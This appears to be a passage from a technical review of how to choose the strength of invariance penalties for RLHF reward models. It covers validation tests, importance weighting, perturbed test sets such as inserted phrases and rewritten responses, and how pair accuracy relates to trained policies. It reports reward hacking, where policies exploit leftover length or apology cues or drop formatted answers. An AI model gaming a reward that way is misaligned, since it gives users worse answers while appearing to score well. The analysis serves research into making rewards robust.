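Suppose that a penalty has reduced $w$ in the worked example to 0.1. Given the label, the correlation between score difference and cue gap is $\rho = w/\sqrt{1+w^2}$, or about 0.10. To detect a correlation of $\rho$ with 80% probability, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs roughly

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2$$

independent observations, which comes to about 790. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $w$, with the model's accuracy under training conditions and after a reversal.

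| Remaining $w$ | Correlation given the label | Pairs for 80% power | Power with 200 pairs | Accuracy, training conditions | Accuracy, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 3,150 | 11% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 790 | 29% | 77% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 200 | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 93 | 99% | 81% | 66% |

With 200 pairs, a model with $w$ = 0.1 passes the test 71% of the time, so passing is weak evidence of invariance. The test's real power may be lower than the implied 29%, because pairs that share a prompt are not independent observations.

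The losses from a missed dependence are fairly small here. A model with $w$ = 0.1 gets 72% right after a reversal, compared with 75% for full invariance and 41% for the model that ordinary validation would choose. Even a small validation set can rule out a penalty that is much too weak. But the losses are small only for pairs like those in the example, since a policy that can make its answers much longer will gain from any positive $w$.

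The usual significance test also gives developers a reason to use less data, because a smaller validation set makes it easier to pass. A developer could instead keep a model only if the data rule out a correlation larger than some tolerance. With 200 pairs and an observed correlation of 0.05, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.19, so the model would fail at a tolerance of 0.1. Under the usual test for equivalence, a fully invariant model would need about 850 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing at that tolerance.

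A model can't reduce the correlation by shrinking all its scores, as it can with the MMD under a fixed kernel. But correlation can miss a curved relationship, such as a reward that peaks at medium length, so it makes sense to check both measures.

### Combining accuracy and discrepancy in one score

A developer could also avoid the cut-off by adding the two measurements. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, score each model as 0.8 times its validation loss plus 0.2 times the MMD between the training domains' features, and choose the model with the lowest score. They set the 0.2 by judgement and report similar results for values from 0.1 to 0.3. To avoid extremes, they consider only models between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss within each configuration.

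Their theorem concerns the smallest possible discrepancy between the known and unknown domains for a given limit on the loss. This discrepancy never rises as the limit loosens, but it could stay flat, so the theorem allows a trade-off between accuracy and invariance without proving their conclusion that the two must conflict. The theorem also involves an unseen domain, while the score can measure only the domains in hand.

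The rule picked better models than pooled validation for 7 of 12 training methods on PACS, 8 of 12 on another set of photographs and 9 of 12 on Colored MNIST with colour reversed. But average accuracy on PACS fell from 84.4% to 84.0%, because the losses were larger than the gains, and on the reversed colours it rose only from 10.2% to 11.4%. Risk extrapolation improved most on the reversed colours, but only to 15.6%, compared with 49.9% under Li and colleagues' balanced validation. As in DomainBed, the gains there were probably small because an MMD between domains doesn't target colour.

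A reward-model developer could apply the MMD to length bins so that it targets the right cue. But choosing the weights in the combined score would then mostly amount to choosing λ. A score of 0.8 times the loss plus 0.2 times the MMD ranks models exactly as the loss plus 0.25 times the MMD does. If training used the same MMD, the model with λ = 0.25 was trained to minimise that sum. With enough data, the rule will therefore select roughly λ = 0.25, regardless of how the cue is likely to change.

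### A weight with a meaning

λ would be easier to choose if it corresponded to something a developer could reason about, such as the size of the expected shift. Kania and Wit (2022) derive such a weight for linear regression in *Causal Regularization*. They need data from two sets of conditions, one of them shifted, and they assume that the shift changes the predictors but does not directly affect the outcome.

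Let $R_0$ be a model's average squared error in the original conditions and $R_A$ its error in the shifted ones. Consider every shift up to $\gamma$ times as strong as the observed one, where strength is measured by second moments, which behave like variances. The model's worst error over all of these is

$$R_0 + \gamma\,(R_A - R_0).$$

Suppose one model has errors of 1.0 and 1.2, and another has errors of 1.2 and 1.25. If shifts are no stronger than the observed one, the first model is better, because its worst error is 1.2 and the second's is 1.25. But if shifts can be up to five times as strong, the first model's worst error rises to 2.0, and the second model is better with a worst error of 1.45.

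Kania and Wit minimise $\tfrac12(R_A + R_0) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(R_A - R_0)$. When $\lambda = 2\gamma - 1$, this equals the worst error over shifts up to $\gamma$ times as strong as the one in the data. Setting $\lambda = 1$ therefore protects against shifts as strong as the one in the data, and $\lambda = 9$ protects against shifts five times as strong. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary least squares.

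If the developer can't say how strong a shift to expect, Kania and Wit recommend choosing λ by cross-validation on the size of the difference $R_A - R_0$. They prove that, in large samples, this does as well as a choice made with full knowledge of both distributions. Unlike leave-one-domain-out validation, it keeps both sources in training. The criterion is designed to guard against arbitrarily strong shifts, so it has no accuracy term, and with enough data it selects the most invariant model available. In simulations with 250 or 1,000 observations from each source, a moderate λ often did much better than the most invariant model, whose estimates were very noisy.

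This rule would be dangerous for a reward model because cross-validation would choose a constant reward, which has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 in both sources and therefore a difference of zero. Linear regression avoids this collapse when the shift affects the causes of the outcome, because the outcome then varies more and a constant prediction gets worse. A reward-model developer could specify the shift in the same way, but would have to require a minimum accuracy, and the formula linking λ to $\gamma$ would no longer hold exactly.

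### Using unlabelled responses from the policy

Developers can sample unlabelled responses from the policy they plan to deploy. Importance-weighted validation uses these samples and the old labelled pairs to estimate the loss on new responses. It multiplies the loss on each validation input by $\beta(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, which is how common that input is in the new conditions relative to the old ones.

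For preference pairs the developer can calculate this ratio directly, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If annotators would judge a given pair in the same way whichever policy wrote it, their choice probabilities cancel and leave

$$\beta = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

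where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. Ackermann and colleagues use these weights to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, and report better final policies on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new labels. They don't use them to choose a penalty, but a developer could compute the weighted validation loss for each λ.

The weights can become very large. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely than the old one did, the ratio for that response is about 17,000. A few pairs may then determine the whole estimate, and Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. They describe two standard remedies, which are to raise each weight to a power below 1 or to replace the denominator with a mixture of the old and new distributions. An even mixture caps the weight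 at 2. Both remedies make the estimate steadier by moving it back towards training conditions.

Deep embedded validation, which You and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimates the ratio from the model's internal features instead of the raw input. Training for invariance usually brings the two feature distributions closer together, so the weights vary less. The method also corrects for chance variation in the weights. If $\bar L$ is the average weighted loss and $\bar W$ the average weight, which should be 1, the score is

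$$\bar L - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,W)}{\operatorname{Var}(W)}\,(\bar W - 1).$$

This correction can go wrong. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out that the score has no upper or lower limit and can become very large when the weights barely vary.

A larger problem is that importance weighting assumes labels depend on the inputs in the same way everywhere. In the worked example, the true log-odds in training are about $1.35\,(q + 1.25\,s)$. If that formula stays the same, $w$ = 1.25 remains the best choice for any mixture of pairs, so no importance weights will make a stronger penalty score better. Importance weighting helps when the model is too simple to fit the labels everywhere and has to do better on some pairs than on others, but it doesn't help when the cue stops predicting the label, because that changes the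 formula.

The assumption is plausible for complete texts, since the same annotators should judge the same two answers in the same way, but much less plausible for a model's internal features. If those features capture length but not padding, a padded answer looks the same as a careful long one, and the old labels favour it. Deep embedded validation computes its weights from such features, which makes the weights more stable but relies on the less plausible version of the assumption. If annotators reward length for its own sake, even perfect weights will reproduce that preference.

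In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) tested both methods for choosing λ on engineering simulations. They trained 1,508 models with penalties that align features between training and target conditions. For each of 13 combinations of task and network, they report the most accurate pairing of penalty and selection rule. The most accurate pairing used ordinary validation on the training conditions in six combinations, importance weighting in four and deep embedded validation in three.

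The simulator in these tasks always gives the same output for the same input, so labels depend on inputs in the same way everywhere, yet neither method was consistently better. One reason may be that the training and target parameters came from separate ranges, so importance weighting had few, if any, training examples similar to the target data to weight more heavily. The same problem would arise for a reward model scoring answers longer than any in the preference data.

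### Tolerances, hidden dependence and unmeasured cues

Someone still has to decide how much dependence, $\tau$, to accept. Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD is at most $\tau$ in a population where cue and label are unrelated, changing their association raises the loss by less than $2\tau$. This bound assumes that the label can be recovered from the model's representation and that the loss belongs to the family of functions over which the MMD is computed.

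In practice the bound is too loose to set λ. A squared MMD of 0.01 gives $\tau$ = 0.1, which allows the loss to rise by almost 0.2. For comparison, a constant reward has a loss of only 0.69. To guarantee a rise below 0.02, the squared MMD would have to be at most 0.0001. With 1,000 responses in each group, the simplest estimate of the squared MMD can be biased upward by twenty times that amount.

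Even a tolerance of zero would not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because independence is the weaker property. As Veitch and colleagues note, the reward may still depend on the cue at values that the data don't contain. For example, a reward that ignores length up to 1,000 words could rise steeply after that, and no test on shorter answers would reveal it.

Researchers often still select models on test data when they expect a cue's association with the label to change. For example, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) sets λ to 1,000,000 and selects models on the test domain when the association between colour and label changes. When only the style of the images changes, it sets λ to 1 and selects models on the training domains. Choosing between these values requires knowing which kind of shift to expect.

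All the methods that test or reweight a cue need someone to identify it first. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) likewise assumes that the cues and their possible values are known. Makar and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to find out what a model relies on, but say that deciding what counts as a shortcut takes judgement about the problem.

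Testing many cues also makes it more likely that an invariant model will fail by chance. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a fully invariant model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. But a model that relies on a cue missing from the list can pass. If confident tone predicts the label and nobody has measured it, every candidate can pass the test for length, and the accuracy comparison will then favour the model that relies most on tone.

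## Can a test set with deliberately altered cues replace real out-of-distribution preferences?

A test set with deliberately altered cues can only partly replace real out-of-distribution preferences. To build such a bias-perturbed test set, a developer can take ordinary preference pairs and lengthen a response or give it a flattering opening. If the reward model no longer ranks a pair the same way, it may be relying on the altered cue, and this evidence can be enough to reject a λ that is far too small. The test reveals little about unaltered cues, and it includes no human judgements of the responses a new policy will write.

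A test set with perfect edits could fully replace real preferences for the edited cue. Suppose that in the worked example, where the score difference is $q + w\,s$, a developer could swap the cue between the two responses in every pair without changing their quality. The cue gap $s$ would change sign while the quality gap $q$ and the label stayed the same, so accuracy on the swapped pairs would equal the accuracy computed earlier for a reversed cue, such as 41% for a model whose reliance on the cue is $w$ = 1.25.

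Even so, a fully swapped set is a poor choice for tuning λ, because the best $w$ on it is −1.25, which penalizes length. Pooling the original pairs with their swapped copies makes the cue uninformative instead of misleading. Accuracy on the pooled set is 63% at $w$ = 1.25 and 70% at $w$ = 0.6, and it peaks at 75% at $w$ = 0.

### Inserting, rewriting and resampling

The simplest alteration is to insert a fixed phrase. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in their training data. For the test, they sampled 8 or 64 responses to each prompt, added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of them, and recorded how often the top-ranked response contained it. The insertion changes no other words, and because it is random, the phrase's presence is independent of response quality.

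A model that ignored the phrase would pick responses containing it at the rate of insertion, while one that always favoured it would pick such a response whenever one was available. At a 5% insertion rate, that would be 34% of the time with 8 responses and 96% with 64, so a large sample makes a preference for even a rare cue easier to detect. Models trained with RRM's augmented data picked responses containing the phrase less often than ordinary models did.

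Developers can easily insert a phrase into a response, but making the response longer or more confident requires changing more of the text. For those cues, they ask a language model to rewrite the response, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did to add jargon or lists. The rewrite is supposed to keep the meaning the same, but how well it does so depends on the rewriting model.

*reWordBench* (2025) uses both approaches to alter RewardBench pairs. Some edits follow a template, such as putting quotation marks around the text, so they can't change the meaning. Others come from models that paraphrase a response or translate it into Spanish and back. The paraphrases looked reasonable in small manual checks but aren't strictly guaranteed to keep the same meaning. All the top RewardBench models it tested were brittle under minor edits.

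Resampling changes which pairs are in the test set without altering their text. In RRM's original training data, the longer response was preferred about 60% of the time. From 1,000 such pairs, a developer could keep all 400 in which the shorter response won and a random 400 of the rest, so that the longer response wins half the time. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) balanced its chest X-ray test sets this way, making disease equally common in men and women and across three age groups.

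Selecting existing pairs in which people preferred the shorter response keeps real responses and real human labels, but it doesn't hold quality fixed. The shorter response in these pairs may have been much better than the other one, which would make the pairs unusually easy to rank.

A developer can also pair existing responses with different prompts. Liu and colleagues point out that pairing two responses with a question neither answers helps estimate how much a model relies on features unrelated to the prompt. If the longer response consistently scores higher, length is probably the reason. This method needs no new labels, but some off-topic responses should still score differently, since dangerous instructions are worse than a harmless recipe whatever the question was.

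### Accuracy, flips and changes in reward

Accuracy on altered pairs is the share in which the preferred response still scores higher. This assumes that the alteration hasn't changed which response is better. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose ranking changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(d_i) \neq \operatorname{sign}(\tilde d_i)\big],$$

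where $d_i$ is the score difference in pair $i$ before the alteration and $\tilde d_i$ the difference afterwards. Accuracy can hide flips. If 10% of pairs go from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't move but the flip rate is 20%.

The change in reward, $r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)$, compares an altered response $\tilde y$ with its original $y$. It can detect a dependence too small to flip any ranking, but its average can understate that dependence. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They altered the prompt instead of the response, swapping "black" with "white" or "female" with "male", and used an open reward model called Skywork to score identical responses under both versions. The average reward was 0.24 higher under the white and male prompts. The average size of the change, ignoring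 its direction, was 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender, which means that many changes in opposite directions had cancelled out.

Not all of these changes affect ranking. A 0.24 offset shared by every response to a prompt cancels out when the model compares two of those responses. But Demir and colleagues also found that a response scored higher under the prompt it had been written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, and this bonus can change which response ranks higher.

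Edited responses can detect dependence with fewer comparisons than the test described earlier, which needed about 790 pairs to detect $w$ = 0.1 with 80% probability, because comparing a response with its own altered copy removes the variation in quality between responses. If each edit adds one unit of the cue and also shifts quality at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same detection takes about $(2.8 \times 0.3 / 0.1)^2 \approx 71$ edits. But if the edits shift quality in a consistent direction, the estimate of $w$ is biased, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

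### Why invariance needs a second test

A constant reward doesn't change when a response is altered, so its flip rate is zero. Its accuracy reveals the problem, because breaking ties at random gives 50%. A strong MMD penalty encourages the model to shrink its scores, which is harder to notice because the changes in reward get smaller while accuracy and the flip rate stay the same. A developer who chose λ by the change in reward would therefore favor values that shrink the scores.

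The remedy is to make a second set of edits that do alter quality, and check that the reward changes. In the worked example, if $k$ is the overall scale of the scores, one more unit of the cue changes the reward by $kw$ and one more unit of quality changes it by $k$. The ratio of the first change to the second is $w$, which doesn't depend on $k$. Nobody knows how many units of quality a real edit adds, but a developer who applies the same two sets of edits to every candidate can still compare their ratios. The ratio is unstable when the reward is nearly constant, so it also makes sense to require that most quality edits move the reward in the right direction.

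### A planted phrase and an edited answer

Yang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on CausalRM, their method with a split internal representation. For the invariance test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred and 20% of the rejected responses in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of the preferred and 30% of the rejected responses, so it no longer predicted the label.

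The quality test used separate models trained on mathematics. Each edit replaced the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one, or the final answer in an incorrect solution with the right one, and left the working unchanged. There were 700 edits in each direction. The table includes GoalRM, which uses a contrastive loss to shape the model's internal representation, and InfoRM, the information-bottleneck method of Miao and colleagues. Changes are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

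| Method | Accuracy with planted phrase | Change from ordinary training and testing | Reward fell when answer became wrong | Reward rose when answer became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | −11.4 | 65.0 | 63.7 |
| GoalRM | 62.2 | −8.9 | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 | 29.1 | 27.6 |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 | 86.1 | 86.6 |

InfoRM's results show why the second test is necessary. It ranks second among the methods on the planted-phrase test, but its reward fell in only 29.1% of cases when a correct answer became wrong, far less often than the ordinary model's. The dialogue and mathematics models are different, so this compares methods rather than individual models. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that a compressed reward can become less sensitive to everything, including correctness.

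The answer edits are also an imperfect test of quality. A solution whose working leads to 12 but whose final answer is 15 is unusual, and a model that judged mainly the working would have some reason to change its score only slightly. InfoRM still ranked 82.5% of unedited out-of-distribution mathematics pairs correctly, close to the ordinary model's 83.0%, so it evidently used features other than the final answer.

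The ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, more than following the phrase would explain on its own. The phrase was inserted into each response independently with 30% probability, so exactly one response has it in 42% of test pairs. If the model always chose that response, it would be right on half of those pairs. If it also kept its usual 70.6% accuracy on the rest, it would score 62% overall, but it scored 59.2%.

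The likely explanation is that planting the phrase also made training worse. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time, so the model could predict most of these preferences without learning about quality. The drop is measured against a model trained without the phrase, so it combines the effects of worse training and an altered test. Scoring the same trained model with and without the phrase in the test set would separate them.

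Yang and colleagues also tested two methods that require the cue to be specified in advance. Given the phrase as the cue, the MMD penalty reached 67.1% and ODIN 66.7%, about the same as InfoRM, which was not given the cue. As in the length comparison, they do not report the weight of the MMD penalty.

### Quality-changing and neutral pairs

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses both kinds of edit in training. A language model names five attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy. It then writes a better version of each rejected response and a worse version of each preferred one, changing one attribute at a time. Each original and its rewrite form a quality-changing pair, which gets an ordinary preference label.

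Crome's neutral pairs place two responses under an unrelated question and label them a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, each neutral pair adds

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ. The term is smallest when the scores are equal, so it works as an invariance penalty made of examples. A constant reward would minimise it, but would fail on every quality-changing pair. Srivastava and colleagues kept λ at 1 in all their experiments, so this weight too awaits a selection rule.

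The Crome paper reports tests on its own reconstruction of *reWordBench*, because the original data were unpublished. The figures are percentage accuracies for models based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The pairwise models read both responses together and choose one, while the Bradley-Terry models score each response separately.

| Model | Ordinary validation | RewardBench | Altered pairs | Difference between the last two |
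|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 74.55 | 81.22 | 59.97 | 21.25 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.20 | 82.54 | 64.68 | 17.86 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 74.02 | 87.84 | 72.71 | 15.13 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 74.60 | 79.14 | 61.48 | 17.66 |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 74.75 | 83.46 | 65.69 | 17.77 |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 74.00 | 85.46 | 69.81 | 15.65 |

In both settings, Crome came last on ordinary validation by about a point but first on the altered pairs by 4 to 8 points, so choosing by ordinary validation would have ruled it out.

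The last column separates robustness from general accuracy only roughly, because some alterations apply only to code or mathematics. Among the Bradley-Terry models, RRM scores 4.2 points higher than the ordinary model on altered pairs, but it also scores 4.3 points higher on the original pairs. On this evidence, RRM improved the model's accuracy but not its robustness to altered text, while Crome improved both. A developer comparing values of λ by accuracy on altered pairs should therefore also check accuracy on the original versions of those pairs.

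The best kind of neutral pair also depends on the test set. In one variant, a language model rewrites the rejected response to match the preferred one in quality while keeping its own style, and the pair counts as a tie. This variant did best on altered pairs, while the unrelated-question variant did best on RewardBench, an ordinary benchmark. Choosing between the two variants using altered pairs would therefore lead to the opposite decision from using RewardBench.

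### Deciding whether the change should matter

Before counting a change in reward as an error, someone has to decide that the altered feature is irrelevant to the request. Length is usually irrelevant, but not if the user asked for one sentence. Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong.

Demir and colleagues made this decision explicit for 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled a pair invariant if both prompts should get the same answer (cooking instructions), dependent if the answers should differ (a request for notable female or male filmmakers), and agnostic if either would be reasonable (advice before a blind date). They labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic, so a test that treated every swap as irrelevant would have been wrong or questionable for about a third of the pairs.

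The proportion of invariant prompts varies by subject. None of the 82 prompts about public figures was invariant, and 23% of health questions were dependent or agnostic, in some cases because sex or race affects a medical risk. A language model assigned the labels using a policy written with domain experts, and prompts with a positive framing counted as invariant by default. Demir and colleagues call the labels "contestable normative claims". They plan to release the pairs without the evaluation rubrics so that nobody mistakes those judgements for ground truth.

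A bias-perturbed preference set requires the same judgement, but the judgement is easier to overlook. A developer who lengthens responses and expects the reward to stay the same has already decided that the extra length should not count. If annotators were right to prefer the longer versions, a λ chosen on this set will be too large.

### When the edit changes quality

Rewriting a response to change its length often changes its quality too. Srivastava and colleagues cite this as a weakness of using paraphrases as neutral pairs, and add that paraphrases lack the variety of superficial differences found in real use. Their own method, Crome, also depended on the quality of the rewriting model. Its accuracy on altered pairs fell from 72.7% to 67.9% when they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma 3, though it still beat both alternatives.

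An edit that changes quality can make a good model look biased. Suppose a rewriter lengthens the rejected response in every pair of the worked example and also improves it by 0.3 on the quality scale. A model that ignores length would then agree with 65% of the old labels instead of 75%. The 10-point drop looks like length bias, but it occurs because the improvements made some of the old labels wrong.

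The rewriter can also hide a bias. If its padding lowers the quality of each response by 0.1 per added unit of length, a reward model that gives length a weight of $w$ = 0.1 shows no average change in reward.

*RATE* (2024) reduces this problem with rewrites of rewrites. A language model asked to lengthen a response may also remove its typos or make it more formal, so the result can differ from the original in more than length. *RATE* has the model shorten the lengthened response again, then compares the two rewrites. Neither should contain the original typos, so they should differ mainly in length. This works for incidental changes that happen once, but it would not cancel damage that builds up with every rewrite, or facts that the model adds when lengthening the text and drops when shortening it.

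Inserted phrases avoid these problems but are much cruder than natural biases. An inserted phrase has no connection with quality except the one the researchers created, so a model can ignore it and lose nothing. This is not true of length, so a penalty strength that works well for an inserted phrase may do real damage when applied to length.

Planting a phrase in the training data also tests only the training method. The λ that works best in this experiment is tuned to a different data set and cue, so there is no reason to expect it to suit the model a developer intends to use. To choose λ for that model, the developer has to train candidate models on the real preferences and alter only the test responses.

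### Tuning on one cue and testing on another

A test set built by altering the penalised cue shows whether the penalty reduced the reward model's reliance on that cue. To learn about anything else, a developer needs a second cue that was not used to choose λ.

Penalising reliance on one cue can change how much a model relies on another. Suppose that length and flattery are each as informative as the cue in the worked example, and have a correlation of 0.5 given the label. The most accurate model then gives each a weight of 0.83. If training removed all direct reliance on length, the best weight on flattery would rise by half, to 1.25. Length edits wouldn't change this model's score, so it would get a perfect result on a test made of such edits.

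A penalty that makes the score uncorrelated with length, given the label, has a different side effect. The best model under this penalty keeps its weight of 0.83 on flattery and gives length a weight of −0.42, because the two contributions cancel in the data. This model satisfies the penalty completely and would pass a test of independence, but editing the length of responses would show that extra words lower the reward.

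Wang and colleagues' conditional penalty had a similar side effect. It reduced the influence of a person's age on decisions but increased the influence of gender.

If the penalty covers several cues under one λ, the developer can choose λ on length edits, measure the result on flattery edits, and then swap the two. If both rounds give similar values of λ and quality edits still change the reward, the developer has some reason to expect λ to work on a third cue. The penalties must first be put on the same scale, because the MMD penalty sums over many pairs of length bins but only one pair for the presence or absence of a phrase. If the penalty covers only length, the developer can use the flattery edits to check for side effects. In either case, the pairs used to choose λ should be separate from those used to compute the reported score.

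Crome provides some evidence that robustness can extend to cues nobody targeted. It was trained without a list of spurious cues or any of the benchmark's alterations, yet its pairwise version beat the alternatives on 21 of the 23 alterations. These include typos, irrelevant text and misleading comments in code, but none is designed to add flattery or a confident tone. Srivastava and colleagues say it is still an open question how well the method handles cues very different from those in its training data.

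The format of the test matters as well as the cue. When training a policy, Demir and colleagues tried three strengths for a penalty that reduces demographic differences. The strongest did best on a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, but did worse than the middle one when language models judged whether open-ended answers were free of bias. They chose the middle strength, but would have chosen the strongest if they had used only the yes-or-no test.

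### Do gains on altered pairs predict gains on natural shifts?

Ibrahim and colleagues studied a related question with X-ray classifiers. They used a generative model to make 16 versions of each image, varying the patient's apparent sex and age, and measured how much each classifier's predicted probability of disease changed. Across 21 classifiers with different amounts of planted bias, this change correlated strongly with the gap in accuracy between real groups of patients. They also measured the real gaps by race, although they had altered only sex and age in the images.

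This supports using altered examples to rank models from less to more biased. But Ibrahim and colleagues planted the biases, and most were severe. On images from a different collection, the classifier with no planted bias changed its decision on 14.3% of altered images, compared with 15.8% for the most sex-biased classifier and 17.4% for the most age-biased. Differences that small would be hard to use for choosing between neighbouring values of λ. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend their measures alongside evaluation on external data, not as a replacement for it.

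For reward models, the evidence is more indirect. Yang and colleagues report dialogue results for the same four methods on both the planted phrase and four natural out-of-distribution collections, which makes a rough comparison possible. These are the gains over an ordinary reward model, in percentage points:

| Method | Gain with planted phrase | Gain on natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| GoalRM | 3.0 | 1.0 |
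| InfoRM | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| CausalRM | 11.4 | 2.6 |

CausalRM ranks first on both the planted phrase and the natural collections, but the gains on the natural collections are much smaller, and InfoRM's almost disappears. InfoRM ranks second on the planted phrase and GoalRM ranks second on the natural collections, so a developer choosing between them would pick a different one depending on the test. Three methods are too few to establish how well the gain on one test predicts the gain on the other, and the models in the first column were trained on different data from those in the second. The natural collections also differ from the training set in many ways besides stock phrases, so a method that only ignores such phrases can't be expected to gain much on them.

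## Does a weight that looks right on preference pairs hold up when a policy is trained on the reward?

A weight that looks right on preference pairs does not reliably hold up when a policy is trained on the reward. Pair accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses, but a policy in training generates new ones and shifts towards those that score well, including those the reward model overrates. A dependence on length too weak to show up in pair accuracy can therefore strongly affect what the policy writes.

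### How a small leftover cue grows

Suppose a penalty has removed nearly all of a reward model's reliance on the cue, so that a response with quality $q$ and cue $s$ gets a reward of $q + 0.1\,s$. As the earlier calculations showed, this model ranks pairs about as accurately as one that ignores the cue, and a test on a few hundred pairs would probably not detect the remaining reliance.

Now suppose a policy can raise $s$ by 10 units while losing 0.5 in quality. The reward changes by $0.1 \times 10 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so training favours the worse response. Halving the leftover coefficient to 0.05 would reduce this gain to zero, but a policy that could add 20 units for the same loss of quality would gain 0.5 again. The harm depends on how far the policy can raise $s$ for a given loss of quality. Preference pairs can't show that, because the gaps in $s$ between their responses have a standard deviation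 of only 1.

The penalty for drifting from the initial policy limits the damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, start from the standard result that, with a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. If quality and cue vary independently among the initial policy's responses, each normally distributed with variance 1, this policy raises the average cue by $0.1/\beta$. That is 1 unit at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 10 units at $\beta$ = 0.01. In this idealised case average quality rises too, by $1/\beta$, so the leftover cue does little harm while better answers are still within reach. It becomes harmful once the policy runs out of ways to improve, or once extra length starts to cost quality.

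*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a real example of a reward model that had inadvertently learned to score apologies highly. If apologies are only occasional in the preference data, this flaw might hardly affect accuracy on the pairs, but a policy trained on the reward can apologise in every response.

### Similar pair accuracy, different policies

The mathematics experiments of Yang and colleagues contain the clearest contrast. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this stage, to train a policy on each of their reward models, then measured how often its final answers were correct. These are the out-of-distribution averages, in per cent:

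| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 82.5 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 85.6 | 89.6 |

InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained on it finished 33 points below the ordinary model's policy and 30 points below its own starting score. GoalRM had the lowest pair accuracy but produced the second-best policy.

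Yang and colleagues traced the InfoRM collapse to formatting. As training went on, the policy frequently wrote truncated solutions without the boxed final answer that the grading program needs, so many responses were marked wrong even if their reasoning was sound. The 49.9% is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the policy could still do, and grading the working might have produced a higher score. The reward still failed, though. The initial policy scored 80.0% under the same grading, so it must usually have boxed its answers, and training made it do so less often.

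In the earlier answer-edit test, InfoRM's reward usually didn't fall when a correct final answer was made wrong, so the policy may have lost very little reward by leaving the answer out. Pair accuracy wouldn't reveal this if both solutions in most pairs had a final answer.

The weight may have been too high for this task, and InfoRM did reasonably well on dialogue, so we can't conclude that information bottlenecks fail in general. In out-of-distribution dialogue comparisons, CausalRM's policy won 51.3% and lost 16.1% against the ordinary model's policy, but won only 38.7% and lost 19.5% against InfoRM's.

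### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, tested how well a benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness. On most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. They first compared the benchmark with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks its highest-scoring one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models and seven sets of tasks, with $n$ = 16, average scores on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling had a correlation of 0.87.

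They then trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks used to judge these policies. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tasks, so its figures can't be compared directly with those in the last column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
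| Three weak ones that match the policy | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on a different base model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
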